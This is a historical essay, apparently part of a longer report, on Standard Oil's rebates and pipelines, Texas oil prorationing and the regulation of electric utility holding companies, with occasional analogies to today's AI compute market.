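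It still changed the industry. In 1871 and 1872 Standard bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries, according to the Supreme Court's 1911 opinion, cited in Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (2012). Standard's lawyers objected that some of these purchases came in late 1871, before anyone had signed the contract. Crane replies that the parties had agreed on the terms by then, that rumours of the deal were spreading, and that Rockefeller used the rebates to persuade rivals to sell. This is convincing, because a refinery's value depends on the freight rates its owner expects to pay.

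### Why the railways paid

Standard kept receiving rebates after 1872, and drawbacks soon reappeared. By 1878 the railways were paying Standard 20 to 35 cents on each barrel that other refiners shipped, according to Financial History (2012). Historians disagree about what the railways were paying for.

Part of the answer may be that Standard was cheap to serve. Crane describes an early version of this argument, which Ambrose Winston made in 1908. Executives of the Lake Shore Railroad claimed that 60 cars of oil a day would let them run whole trains of oil, cutting the round trip between Cleveland and New York from 30 days to 10 and the equipment they needed from $900,000 worth to $300,000. Standard also loaded the oil itself and sometimes accepted the risk of fire. *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (Klein, 2012) reports that the economists Michael Reksulak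 and William Shughart had recently revived the argument.

Crane accepts that some of these savings were real. But nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to them, and Standard's lawyers didn't defend the rebates that way. Drawbacks are even harder to explain as savings. The New York Central used Standard's warehouses and paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for handling rivals' oil, plus 10% of the freight. The 10% depended on the rate the railway charged Standard, not on what the rival paid.

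Suppose that rate was $1.50. If a rival paid the same rate, the railway would owe Standard 33 cents on each of the rival's barrels and keep $1.17. If the railway secretly cut the rival's rate to $1.20, it would still owe Standard 33 cents and keep only 87 cents. This discouraged the railway from giving rivals a discount. Crane also points out that a genuine warehouse fee would have no reason to rise with the distance the oil travelled afterwards.

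Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways were paying Standard to police their cartel. Each railway wanted high rates but was tempted to undercut the others. A refiner with most of the traffic could remove the temptation. If the Erie cut its rates and took 35% of the oil instead of its agreed 27.5%, Standard could move its own shipments to the other two lines until the Erie's share fell back to 27.5%. Standard needed to be large to do this, so the railways helped it grow by charging other refiners more. Granitz and Klein find that Standard lost its power over prices when the railway cartel broke down.

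Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls Granitz and Klein's theory the dominant one but thinks Standard's success is still poorly understood. Lamoreaux sides with Granitz and Klein and considers Priest's evidence consistent with their theory, which explains the drawbacks better than cost savings do.

Tarbell accused Standard of selling kerosene below cost in towns where it had a competitor and making up the loss in towns where it had none. The government later alleged this in more than a hundred local markets. McGee went back to the trial record in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) and said he couldn't find "a single instance" in which Standard had used the tactic to ruin a rival or force a sale.

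McGee also thought the tactic irrational. In a town where Standard sold 900 barrels a month and its rival sold 100, cutting the price to $1 a barrel below cost would lose Standard $900 a month and the rival only $100. It would be cheaper to buy the rival. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) adds that the winner would have to raise prices afterwards without attracting new competitors. But Standard could cover its losses in one town with profits from fifty others, an option a small local dealer didn't have.

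Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, shows that McGee claimed too much. McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, and he treated a lack of proof as evidence of innocence. In Paris, Illinois, a former Standard employee testified that a year of rebates and price-cutting had driven an independent dealer out of business. A current employee denied it, and McGee did not look into it further. In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee as support for a consensus that predatory pricing is rare and rarely works. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, think his one article may be the foundation of the court's position.

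The disagreement about prices mostly doesn't affect the account of the railways. Klein says almost all scholars now accept that preferential railway rates were crucial to Standard's rise in the 1870s, though they disagree about whether Standard had earned them.

### From railways to pipelines

Pipelines threatened the arrangement because they could carry oil far more cheaply than railways. The Pennsylvania Railroad backed Empire Transportation, which owned pipelines and planned to move into refining. Standard fought Empire with the help of the Erie and New York Central railroads, and the Pennsylvania eventually gave up. Standard then bought Empire's pipelines, which gave it control of every pipeline in the oil regions, according to Tarbell's account in The Observatory's *Strengthening the Foundations*.

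Independent producers responded with the Tidewater line, the first to pump oil over the mountains towards the coast. The Observatory's *The Fight for the Seaboard Pipe-Line*, another of Tarbell's chapters, describes how Standard set up its own long-distance pipeline company, tried to wreck Tidewater's credit and bought a third of its shares. The two companies then became allies.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Standard had come to control the only practical way to move oil from the fields east of California to the Atlantic. It refused to carry anyone's oil unless the owner first sold it to Standard, more or less on Standard's terms, and so became, in his words, "master of the fields without the necessity of owning them". By contrast, an AI developer today can choose among several cloud companies and keeps its own model when it rents their chips.

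When Standard did quote a price for carrying other people's oil, it charged at least as much as the railways, according to *The Standard Oil Trust Continued*. It also paid extra for crude in the few areas that a rival pipeline reached, which made it hard for the rival to find oil to carry.

### Influence before there was a regulator

No federal agency supervised railways before 1887 or oil pipelines before 1906, so Standard mostly needed governments to do nothing. Pipeline builders needed permission to cross other people's land, and in 1875 Pennsylvania's legislature considered bills that would have opened pipeline-building to anyone. Sage American History's *Ida Tarbell* includes a passage by Tarbell about Pittsburgh refiners who petitioned against the bills and had about a third of the Pennsylvania district's refining capacity. Standard owned or leased nearly all of Pittsburgh's refineries,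 so it was probably petitioning under other names.

Tarbell also blamed Standard's friends in Congress for shelving the first bill to regulate interstate commerce. In 1887 Pennsylvania legislators defeated the Billingsley Bill, another measure aimed at Standard, and oil producers said bribery was the reason. The Observatory's *The Standard Oil Company and Politics* reproduces Tarbell's account of that fight.

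Investigators had trouble finding out even which companies belonged to Standard. In 1879 a committee of the New York Assembly, under A. Barton Hepburn, examined the railways' dealings with shippers. Its *Report of Special Committee on Railroads* includes the testimony of a refiner who was asked whether he had sold his business to Standard. He first wanted the question explained, then said that Standard "does not practically control our business" and that he knew nothing about the rates at which his oil travelled. Freight could cost a refiner a dollar or two a barrel, so his claim not to know the rates is hard to believe. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, Standard was protecting its private information before there was a regulatory agency to bribe.

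The most serious accusations came from Ohio. Critics said that Standard had bribed state legislators in 1884 to send Henry Payne, the father of its treasurer, to the US Senate. Lamoreaux calls the state legislature's investigation troubling but inconclusive. The US Senate voted 44 to 17 against conducting its own investigation. In 1887, Payne voted against the Interstate Commerce Act.

A few years later Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard's Ohio company because it had joined a trust, which put many companies under one board. Marcus Hanna, a Republican Party boss, wrote to him that involving his office in such a case was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson continued the suit and won in 1892. The court ordered the company to leave the trust but let it keep its charter, and Standard reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive company law.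 In 1896 Standard gave $250,000 to Hanna's fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president.

The best-known evidence is a set of letters that John Archbold, Standard's vice-president, wrote to politicians. According to *Standard Oil Letters*, a newspaper article that draws on *Collier's Weekly*, a man who worked in Archbold's office stole them and sold them to William Randolph Hearst's newspapers through a Standard messenger. Hearst had some of them by the winter of 1904–05 but did not make them public until the 1908 election campaign.

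American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb* reprints several of the letters to Joseph Foraker, a Republican senator from Ohio. In February 1900 Archbold complained about an "objectionable" bill and hoped there would be "no difficulty in killing it". He sent Foraker $15,000 in March and another $15,000 in April. Foraker said he had been working for Standard as a lawyer, nobody had ever paid him for anything he did in public office, and he had returned a later payment of $50,000. The scandal ended his career in the Senate.

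The case of the Pennsylvania pipeline bills comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. More pipelines would have given producers another way to ship their oil, so the public interest is easy to identify, and Standard apparently organised opposition to the bills while hiding its involvement. But the Pennsylvania Railroad also stood to lose traffic, and nobody has shown that Standard's efforts changed the outcome.

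In the Ohio lawsuit, Hanna's letter is good evidence of pressure on Standard's behalf, but the attorney general ignored it. The letters to Foraker show that Archbold paid a senator and wanted bills killed, but not that Foraker killed any. Foraker produced a letter from a former representative named Sheppard, who had written one of the bills Archbold wanted stopped. Sheppard said Foraker had never spoken to him about the bill, but he could not know whom else Foraker had spoken to. The charge that Standard bought Payne's seat remains unproved.

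### The laws against rebates and corporate money

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned secret discrimination between railway customers and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the ban, but it did not cover pipelines. The Act generally punished the railway that gave a rebate and not the customer who received it, so Standard could keep asking for rebates at little risk.

Congress corrected the first weakness with the Elkins Act of 1903, which made customers liable too. Many railways supported it because large customers had been forcing them to give discounts, so the industry and the public wanted the same rule. In 1907 Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis used the act to fine Standard's Indiana company $29 million, but an appeals court reversed his decision the following year. President Theodore Roosevelt thought the fine excessive but would have preferred the court to reduce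 it rather than overturn it, according to the archive's summary of his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles J. Bonaparte* (1908).

The government also got better information after Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in 1903 to investigate large companies. In 1906 the bureau reported that Standard was still getting what amounted to rebates. Lamoreaux credits its work with pushing Congress to close the loophole that year in the Hepburn Act (named after William Hepburn, an Iowa congressman, not the chairman of the New York committee). The bureau couldn't punish anyone, but it gave Congress facts that Standard had kept from earlier investigators.

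In 1907 the Tillman Act made it a crime for corporations to give money to federal election campaigns, as in the 1896 gift to Hanna's fund. Executives could still give their own money, and no agency was responsible for checking who paid for campaigns. The act also did not cover fees to a sitting senator, which is what Foraker said he had received. Roosevelt later had to answer questions about his 1904 campaign, and in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Moses E. Clapp* he denied knowing that anyone had asked Standard for money.

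### The break-up of 1911

The federal government sued Standard in 1906 under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. Two years later, Senator Jonathan Bourne of Oregon tried to arrange a settlement between Archbold and the White House. In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Jonathan Bourne* (1908), Roosevelt called this unwise and said Standard should deal with the attorney general or the government's lawyer. In *Letter from Jonathan Bourne to Theodore Roosevelt* (1908), Bourne still expected the executives to settle it among themselves. They did not settle, and the case went to judgment.

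In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard to break up. The government had to show that the company had set out to exclude others from the trade, and the judges thought the evidence overwhelming. The court did not treat size alone as illegal, so its reasoning would not apply to a company that had grown only by building better data centres or buying more chips.

The order split Standard into 34 companies but gave its shareholders a stake in each, so at first the same people owned all the supposed competitors. Rockefeller grew richer as the shares rose. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* states that several of the companies recombined immediately, though the best-known mergers came much later. Standard Oil of New York merged with Vacuum Oil, another successor, in 1931. The resulting company, by then called Mobil, merged in 1999 with Exxon, formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey.

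It is hard to say how much competition the break-up created. By 1911, new companies built on Texas oil, such as Gulf and Texaco, had already helped reduce Standard's share of refining to roughly two-thirds. The court order probably mattered more for pipelines, because it made several of Standard's pipeline companies independent.

### Pipelines as common carriers

The Hepburn Act made interstate oil pipelines common carriers, which must serve all customers on non-discriminatory terms. Some people now propose the same status for cloud companies. The act went further with railways, banning them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. This was a form of structural separation, a rule that stops one company from owning both a bottleneck and the businesses that depend on it. Congress did not apply the ban to pipelines, so a refiner could still own the pipe that its competitors needed.

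Standard's pipelines in New York and Pennsylvania were already common carriers under state law, but their extensions into New Jersey and Maryland were not. To get round the new duty, Standard took over the extensions itself, so that the common-carrier lines stopped at what Holmes called "insignificant places". Independent producers could demand that Standard carry their oil to these places, but they couldn't sell it there, because there was no market and only Standard had the equipment to receive oil.

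When the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the pipeline owners to file their rates, they sued and won a preliminary injunction. They argued that they carried only their own oil, because they bought it before it entered the pipe, and that Congress was taking their property without compensation.

The Supreme Court rejected these arguments in the Pipe Line Cases of 1914. Holmes reasoned that the companies already carried everybody's oil and merely forced the owners to sell it first. He concluded that Congress could require businesses that were common carriers in substance to become so in form. The court made an exception for the Uncle Sam Oil Company, which piped oil only from its own wells to its own refinery. Holmes compared it to a man pumping a pail of water from his well to his house. Justice Joseph McKenna dissented because he knew of no earlier case in which the law had forced owners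 to open their property to public use.

Later U.S. Supreme Court decisions extended the duty. In *Valvoline Oil Co. v. United States* (1939), the Court held that a refiner that bought oil from other producers was a common carrier even if it piped the oil only to its own refineries. In a later case about the company Champlin, the Court refused to extend the Uncle Sam exception to a pipeline that carried finished products.

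By then the owners had found less obvious ways to keep outsiders away. Some accepted only very large shipments. The Prairie Pipe Line, once part of Standard, required at least 100,000 barrels at a time, far more than most small producers could collect. In 1922, 16 years after the Hepburn Act had supposedly opened the pipelines to everyone, the Interstate Commerce Commission cut this minimum to 10,000 barrels.

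High pipeline rates also put independent refiners at a disadvantage, even if everyone paid the same. Suppose it costs 20 cents to move a barrel and the pipeline charges every refiner 50 cents. A refiner that owns the pipeline gets the 30 cents of profit back as a dividend, so its real cost is 20 cents, the same as if it had received a 30-cent rebate.

The Justice Department made this argument against the major oil companies, and in 1941 they agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The refiners kept their pipelines, but the annual dividends each pipeline could pay them were limited to 7% of the value of its property. In 1959 the Supreme Court rejected the government's attempt to tighten the limit for pipelines built with borrowed money. If refiners put up $1 million and borrowed $9 million to build a $10 million pipeline, they could still take dividends of $700,000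 a year, or 70% of what they had invested.

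## Texas and the limits on oil production, 1930–1972

Texas made oil pipelines in the state common carriers in 1917 and put the Texas Railroad Commission, which had regulated railway rates since 1891, in charge of them. In 1919 the legislature also told the commission to prevent the waste of oil and gas. By the mid-1930s the commission's three elected members were deciding how much oil every well in the state could produce. These limits dealt with a real public problem and also raised the price of oil.

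### Why everyone pumped at once

Oil moves underground across property lines. Under the rule of capture, it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface on their own land, even if it came from under a neighbour's. Suppose ten owners share a reservoir. If they all pump slowly, they recover 6 million barrels, or 600,000 each. If they all pump as fast as they can, the natural pressure that pushes oil towards the wells falls too soon, and they recover only 4 million. But an owner who pumps slowly while the others pump fast gets almost nothing, so they all pump fast.

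In October 1930 a prospector named "Dad" Joiner struck oil in East Texas, in the largest field yet found. It was 43 miles long, and thousands of small operators rushed to drill there, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. The price of crude fell from about $1.10 a barrel, though sources disagree on how far. The low was 10 or 15 cents according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), 5 cents according to *Proration in Texas in 1931* (Donoghue, 1932), and 2 cents according to the State Library. A barrel cost about 80 cents to produce, but operators who had already paid for their wells would still rather sell at 5 cents than earn nothing.

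The Railroad Commission ordered limits on the field's output in April 1931, but operators got an injunction against the order. Texas law let the commission prevent physical waste, such as lost pressure, but not "economic waste", meaning low prices. *Proration in Texas in 1932*, a contemporary account, traces that restriction to an act of 1929. In August 1931 the legislature again refused to allow limits based on market demand.

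Governor Ross Sterling then declared a "state of insurrection" in four counties and sent in 1,100 National Guard soldiers, as a meeting of 1,200 producers had asked him to do. By noon the next day, the soldiers had stopped all production in the field. Sterling was a former president of the oil company Humble, and Jacob Wolters, who commanded the troops, was from the Texas Company, later Texaco. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission recounts that Wolters had just warned the legislature that low prices would ruin producers and the state's finances.

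The courts overturned martial law in 1932. Some operators went on selling "hot oil", produced above the legal limit, and paid inspectors to ignore it. But low prices and falling pressure were hurting small operators too, and in June 90% of those in East Texas asked for the limits to be restored. In November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which let the commission match production to demand.

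The change in Texas law comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most of what Standard Oil did. The law had barred production limits meant to support prices, and the legislature changed it after oilmen petitioned. However, Texas got more than half of its income from petroleum taxes, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, so legislators had their own reason to want higher prices. They also had good reason to fear damage to the oil field.

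### How prorationing worked

Prorationing means dividing a limited total among producers. Each month the commission estimated demand for Texas oil, set a total for the state, and divided it among the fields, sometimes by ordering wells to close on certain days. A law reprinted in The Portal to Texas History's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933* let the commission require sworn statements about demand and collect data on production and storage.

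Each well had a full allowance that depended on its depth, a rough guide to its cost. According to World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, the commission then set the percentage of this allowance that a well could produce. It exempted "stripper wells", old wells that produced ten barrels a day or less. With invented figures, in barrels a day, the calculation would run like this:

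| | First month | Demand falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Output of exempt wells | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Left for other wells | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| Full allowances of those other wells | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Percentage allowed | 40% | 35% |
| Output of a well with an allowance of 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Output of an exempt well | 10 | 10 |

The exempt wells lose nothing when demand falls, so the others have to cut their output by 12.5%.

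The commission also had to divide each field's quota among its owners. In the Hawkins field in 1944, it split half the quota equally among the wells and the other half by acreage, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*. Suppose a field with ten wells on 200 acres may produce 1,000 barrels a day. Each well gets 50 barrels plus 2.5 for every acre, so a well on 2 acres gets 55 barrels and one on 38 acres gets 145. The small owner therefore produces about seven times as much per acre, and some of that oil comes from under the neighbours' land.

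In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a similar formula for the Normanna gas field. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*, the formula had allowed a 0.3-acre tract more than 200 times as much gas as an adjoining 230-acre tract. That figure must be per acre, because the formula gave every well the same basic share.

### How federal law held the limits together

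Texas could not stop hot oil once it had crossed the state border. In 1933 Congress let the president ban such shipments, but in January 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given him too much of its own power. Within seven weeks Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act, which directly banned interstate shipments of oil produced above a state's limits. The federal government now enforced the limits Texas set, and offenders risked six months in jail or a $2,000 fine. The National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey* describes a federal board at Kilgore, in the East Texas field, that checked companies' requests to ship oil.

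Texas had fought for that arrangement. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes wanted federal control of production. Under a short-lived federal scheme, East Texas had taken almost all the cuts while Oklahoma and Kansas produced more. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, hostility to Ickes united the oil industry behind the state commission.

If Texas alone had limited production, its producers would have lost customers to those in other states. In August 1935 Congress approved the Interstate Oil Compact, which initially had six member states. Mitchell Ayer, an oil and gas lawyer writing in the TSCHS Journal (2016), explains that the compact set no binding quotas. State officials met every quarter to compare plans, then each state set its own limit. When new wells in Illinois pushed prices down in the late 1930s, Texas cut its output first and the others followed. Production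 in the compact states fell by 29% in one month, August 1939.

### Conservation or cartel?

The case for conservation is strong for the early years, when uncontrolled pumping was ruining the East Texas field. The commission later imposed costs on producers as well. In 1953 it closed all 2,400 wells in the Spraberry field, where many operators were burning off the gas that came up with their oil. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that the commission had gone too far by closing wells that were not wasting gas.

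There was even a conservation argument for exempting stripper wells. If low prices made owners abandon them, changes underground could make it impossible to restart them. The Supreme Court noted in *Socony-Vacuum* that such wells held about 40% of the country's known reserves.

Conservation explains why Texas needed some limit on production, but the level it chose each month depended mostly on price. A limit meant only to protect a reservoir would depend on how fast that reservoir could safely produce, and wouldn't change because of an oil discovery in Illinois. Between 1956 and 1962 Texas lowered its allowable production from 48% of capacity to 27%, largely because Louisiana was producing more. Import quotas kept out cheaper foreign oil, so Texas crude sold for about $3 a barrel while Persian Gulf oil sold for $1.80. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* accepts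 that prorationing kept prices considerably higher than a free market would have.

### Why small producers often won

Texas restricted cheap wells before expensive ones, whereas a cartel run for the industry's total profit would have closed the expensive wells first. If oil sells for $3 a barrel, moving one barrel of quota from a well that produces it for 50 cents to one that produces it for $2.50 destroys $2 of profit. Libecap and Smith (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, conclude that the quotas favoured high-cost producers and reduced the cartel's total profit. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that wells ran for only eight or nine days a month at the low point in the 1960s, and that companies spent billions drilling unneeded wells. Consumers paid for some of this waste.

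The small producers had more votes than the large companies, and the commissioners had to win elections. Under Stigler's theory, the large companies would be expected to get their way because, being few, they could organise more easily, but the small producers were well organised too. In 1931 a newspaper editor and a former governor chartered a train of thirteen carriages to take protesters to a commission hearing. Many Texans distrusted the large companies, some of which had been part of Standard Oil until the courts broke it up in 1911.

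The commission also needed the small producers' consent, because it could not watch thousands of wells. Ernest Thompson, who joined in 1932 and stayed for more than 32 years, won them over with exceptions to the quota and well-spacing rules. The large companies accepted this because they still got steadier prices. The main losers were fuel buyers, most of whom lived outside Texas and couldn't vote for its railroad commissioners.

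Thompson also hired young geologists and engineers, knowing that most would leave for better-paid jobs in the industry. He expected them to keep supporting the commission after they left. This reverses the usual worry about the revolving door, that it makes regulators favor the industry, but it would still have made the two sides think more alike.

### Private limits and public limits

Some large oil companies tried to support the price of gasoline themselves. In 1934 Ickes asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, the company later called Mobil, to organise committees to end local price wars. Arnott's group found that about 17 independent refiners were producing 600 to 700 railway tank cars of surplus gasoline a month, which they had nowhere to store and had to sell for whatever they could get. Each large company took on one or more of these refiners as a "dancing partner"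 and bought its surplus at the going price. The large companies started buying in March 1935, once the Connally Act seemed to be stopping the hot oil that would have undercut them.

The purchases were small, but the companies' contracts with wholesalers tied the price of far more gasoline to the same market. For example, if the companies bought 2 million gallons of surplus and this raised the price by half a cent a gallon, they would pay an extra $10,000 for the surplus but take in an extra $200,000 on 40 million gallons sold under those contracts.

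In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a jury's convictions of twelve oil companies and five individuals for fixing prices. The companies had argued that the government encouraged them. Ickes had told an industry committee, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." The court replied that Congress had provided one way to get an exemption, with the president's approval, and the companies had not used it. Officials who knew of the plan and "winked at" it could not grant an exemption, and AI firms seeking to coordinate a slowdown face the same difficulty. The law that allowed exemptions had in any case expired in June 1935, and the buying continued well into 1936.

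Three years later, in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much stricter scheme. California growers produced almost all the raisins Americans ate. Under a state programme, a grower with 100 tons of good raisins could sell only 30 through ordinary channels and had to hand over the rest to pools that a committee controlled. The price rose from $45 to at least $55 a ton. The court assumed that a private agreement to do this would have broken the Sherman Act, but it held that the programme was lawful because California had ordered it and punished anyone who disobeyed. A state could not, however, simply give companies permission to break the Act.

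The growers greatly influenced California's order. They could propose a programme, they nominated the committee that drew it up, and it needed their approval in a vote. The court asked whether the state had issued the command, not how independent the state was of the growers. *Parker* therefore protects the decisions of captured regulators as well as independent ones.

### Full production in 1972

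In Texas the commissioners, not the companies, set the quota, and they had a legal right to the data. This left them much better placed than the investigators of the 1870s, when a refiner could claim not to know his own freight rates. But the commission still had to get its estimates of demand from the companies that bought the oil. During the Middle East crisis of 1967, it called their top executives to an emergency conference before raising the state's limit to 3,166,000 barrels a day.

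The commissioners could still make bad decisions when they had good data. In one early case, *People's Petroleum Producers v. Smith*, a federal court found that they had raised the East Texas limit against their own advisers' opinion and without any supporting evidence.

On 16 March 1972 the commission set the allowable at 100% for the following month, because American demand had grown so much that the country needed imports even with Texas producing all it could. Two weeks later it exempted the East Texas field from the increase. The limits had no expiry date, and no court or reformer ended them. The commission lifted them only when they had stopped raising the price, and it kept the power to bring them back. In November 1976 it cut the allowable to 99%, hoping to persuade the federal government to encourage energy conservation and offer more incentives for drilling.

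## American electric utilities and the commissions that regulate them

Texas oil producers wanted the state to limit their output. American electric companies had earlier asked for a public body to set their prices.

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, argued in a speech on 7 June 1898 that electricity would be best and cheapest if one company had sole control of each area. He was addressing the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade group. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints his warning that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor." In return for an exclusive territory, he would let public authorities hold prices to cost plus a reasonable profit.

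An electric company has to buy a lot of equipment before it can sell any power. Suppose it borrows $10 million for a power station and cables. If lenders want 8% interest when they fear a price war, but 5% when the company is protected from competition, protection saves the company $300,000 a year. A rival might spend another $10 million on cables in the same streets without reaching any new customers. Economists call a market like this, which one company can supply more cheaply than two, a natural monopoly.

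The companies also feared city governments, which could build their own power systems or take over private ones. In the same speech, reprinted on the free-market energy blog MasterResource, Insull warned against "municipal socialism". A state commission offered private companies some protection because it gave voters a way to control prices without public ownership.

Most of the industry first thought the plan too radical but came to support it as the threat from cities grew, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *November Birthdays*. In 1907 a committee of Insull's trade group set out principles for state commissions. The National Civic Federation, which brought together business, labour and political leaders, also published detailed recommendations. Its leading members included Insull and John Commons, the labour economist who drew up the principles for Wisconsin's law, according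 to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. Reformers and the regulated industry supported the same law, forming the kind of coalition Yandle later described.

Wisconsin and New York created powerful commissions that year. Wisconsin's commission could set rates, control how much capacity a utility added and decide whether a new company could enter the market, according to a history published by the Cato Institute. A city could still end a company's franchise by buying its assets. Other states copied the law.

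*Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958) describes Insull as a realist who shocked his contemporaries by insisting that a natural monopoly needed public control, whereas Stigler would have expected an industry to ask for control over entry. Accepting public control in exchange for a monopoly could have benefited both utilities and their customers, provided that the commissions kept prices down.

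### Did the early commissions lower prices?

Stigler and Friedland, in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), compared electricity prices in states with and without regulatory commissions at several dates between 1912 and 1937. They allowed for differences in city populations, incomes, fuel costs and the use of hydroelectric power, which could also affect prices. They found little sign that regulation had lowered prices.

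Stigler and Friedland suggested that regulation had no measurable effect on electricity prices because electric companies had less long-run monopoly power than people assumed, and because a commission couldn't really control a company's costs and output from outside. The second explanation anticipates Laffont and Tirole's regulator, who can't see a firm's true costs. Peltzman later wrote that findings like these prepared the way for the capture theory. But a commission that has no effect on prices may be weak or badly informed rather than captured.

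Later work made the result less clear. An account of Stigler's influence by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes estimates implying that regulation cut prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half, but subsequent research superseded those figures too. With fewer than 50 states to compare, even a large effect can be hard to tell from chance. The comparison was also imperfect because cities often controlled rates in states that had no commission.

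In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell found that the first states to adopt commissions were those where electricity prices and profits had been relatively low, and that both rose after regulation began. This supports the capture theory better than Stigler and Friedland's result does, because it suggests that the early commissions protected companies from competition.

### How a small investment controlled a large company

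By the 1920s, a state commission might be regulating a local electric company whose real owners were in another state and controlled it through several layers of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. The promoters who set up these layers raised most of the money at each one from investors who got no vote.

In this invented example, every company raises half its money from bonds and 30% from non-voting shares. The last 20% comes from voting shares, and each company above buys half of them. (In practice it would need one share more than half, or often much less, since small shareholders rarely voted.)

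| | Total assets | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local electric company | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| First holding company | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Second holding company | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |

A promoter with $100,000 therefore controls a $100 million electric company. Some real pyramids were much taller, and a congressional investigation in 1935 found local companies with more than ten layers above them.

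The same structure magnified profits and losses. Suppose bonds pay 5%, non-voting shares pay 6%, and each company pays out all its profits. If the local company earns $6 million before these payments, the promoter gets $83,500 a year on an investment of $100,000. If earnings fall by 15%, the second holding company receives nothing and can't pay its own bondholders. Insull's main holding companies collapsed in 1932, during the Depression. Juries later acquitted him of fraud.

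Holding companies could also take money out of a local company by charging it fees. A commission normally set rates high enough to cover a utility's operating costs and give it a fair return on its investment. Suppose the second holding company in the example owns an engineering firm, which does $400,000 of work for the local company each year and charges $1 million. The commission counts the $1 million as a cost, so customers pay it. The extra $600,000 goes straight to the top of the pyramid. The promoter's share is $300,000 a year, three times the original investment.

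A commission that suspected such a fee needed the engineering firm's accounts, which could be in another state. The courts gave commissions little help. In 1923 the Supreme Court overruled Missouri's commission, which had disallowed part of a fee that a local telephone company paid its parent. *Electricity Restructuring Background* (Abel 1999), a briefing for Congress, traces the holding companies' abuses to the states' inability to regulate the finances of companies with many layers in many states.

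Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. The economists James Bonbright and Gardiner Means estimated that the 40 largest holding companies controlled 89% of American power output in 1931. By 1932, three groups controlled more than 40% of the privately owned industry, and 13 groups controlled about three-quarters. Today five hyperscalers own a similar share of AI compute.

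### Publicity at the customers' expense

In 1928 the Senate told the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the holding companies. The industry had lobbied against an inquiry by a Senate committee, apparently because it expected the commission to be gentler. The commission's inquiry ran until 1935 and filled dozens of volumes.

Investigators found that Insull's trade group and its state committees had spent years campaigning against public ownership. They sent newspapers ready-made articles and placed advertising that the papers were reluctant to lose. They paid professors for research and lectures. They reviewed school textbooks and pressed publishers to change passages that criticised private utilities or favoured city-owned ones. Merlin Aylesworth, the trade group's managing director, had told members not to worry about the expense, because the public would pay it. Utilities could often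 count publicity as an operating cost and recover it from customers through their rates.

State commissions might have noticed some of this spending in the accounts of the companies they regulated, but they were much less likely to see that a local professor's lectures and a newspaper's editorials belonged to one national campaign. The Federal Trade Commission could see the connection because it had the trade group's letters and files. In 1933 the industry dissolved the discredited association and replaced it with the Edison Electric Institute.

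### The Public Utility Holding Company Act

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. Opponents called this part of his 1935 bill the "death sentence". The Senate kept it by a single vote, but the House of Representatives rejected it after receiving an enormous number of letters and telegrams.

Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, became suspicious when more than 800 telegrams arrived from the small town of Warren. He wrote back to some of the supposed senders, who knew nothing about the telegrams. A Senate committee under Hugo Black then summoned witnesses. A teenage telegraph messenger testified that a representative of the Associated Gas and Electric Company had paid him three cents for every name he collected. Other names had come from the town directory, and somebody had burned the original telegrams. Driscoll had noticed the fraud, but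 the committee needed its power to compel testimony and documents to show who had paid for it.

The scandal helped to save a compromise. Brent (2023), in *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*, explains that the Act eliminated holding companies more than two levels above their local subsidiaries and generally limited each surviving group to one connected power system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, would enforce the break-up and supervise the fees that companies charged their subsidiaries. A companion law gave another federal agency control of wholesale electricity sales between states.

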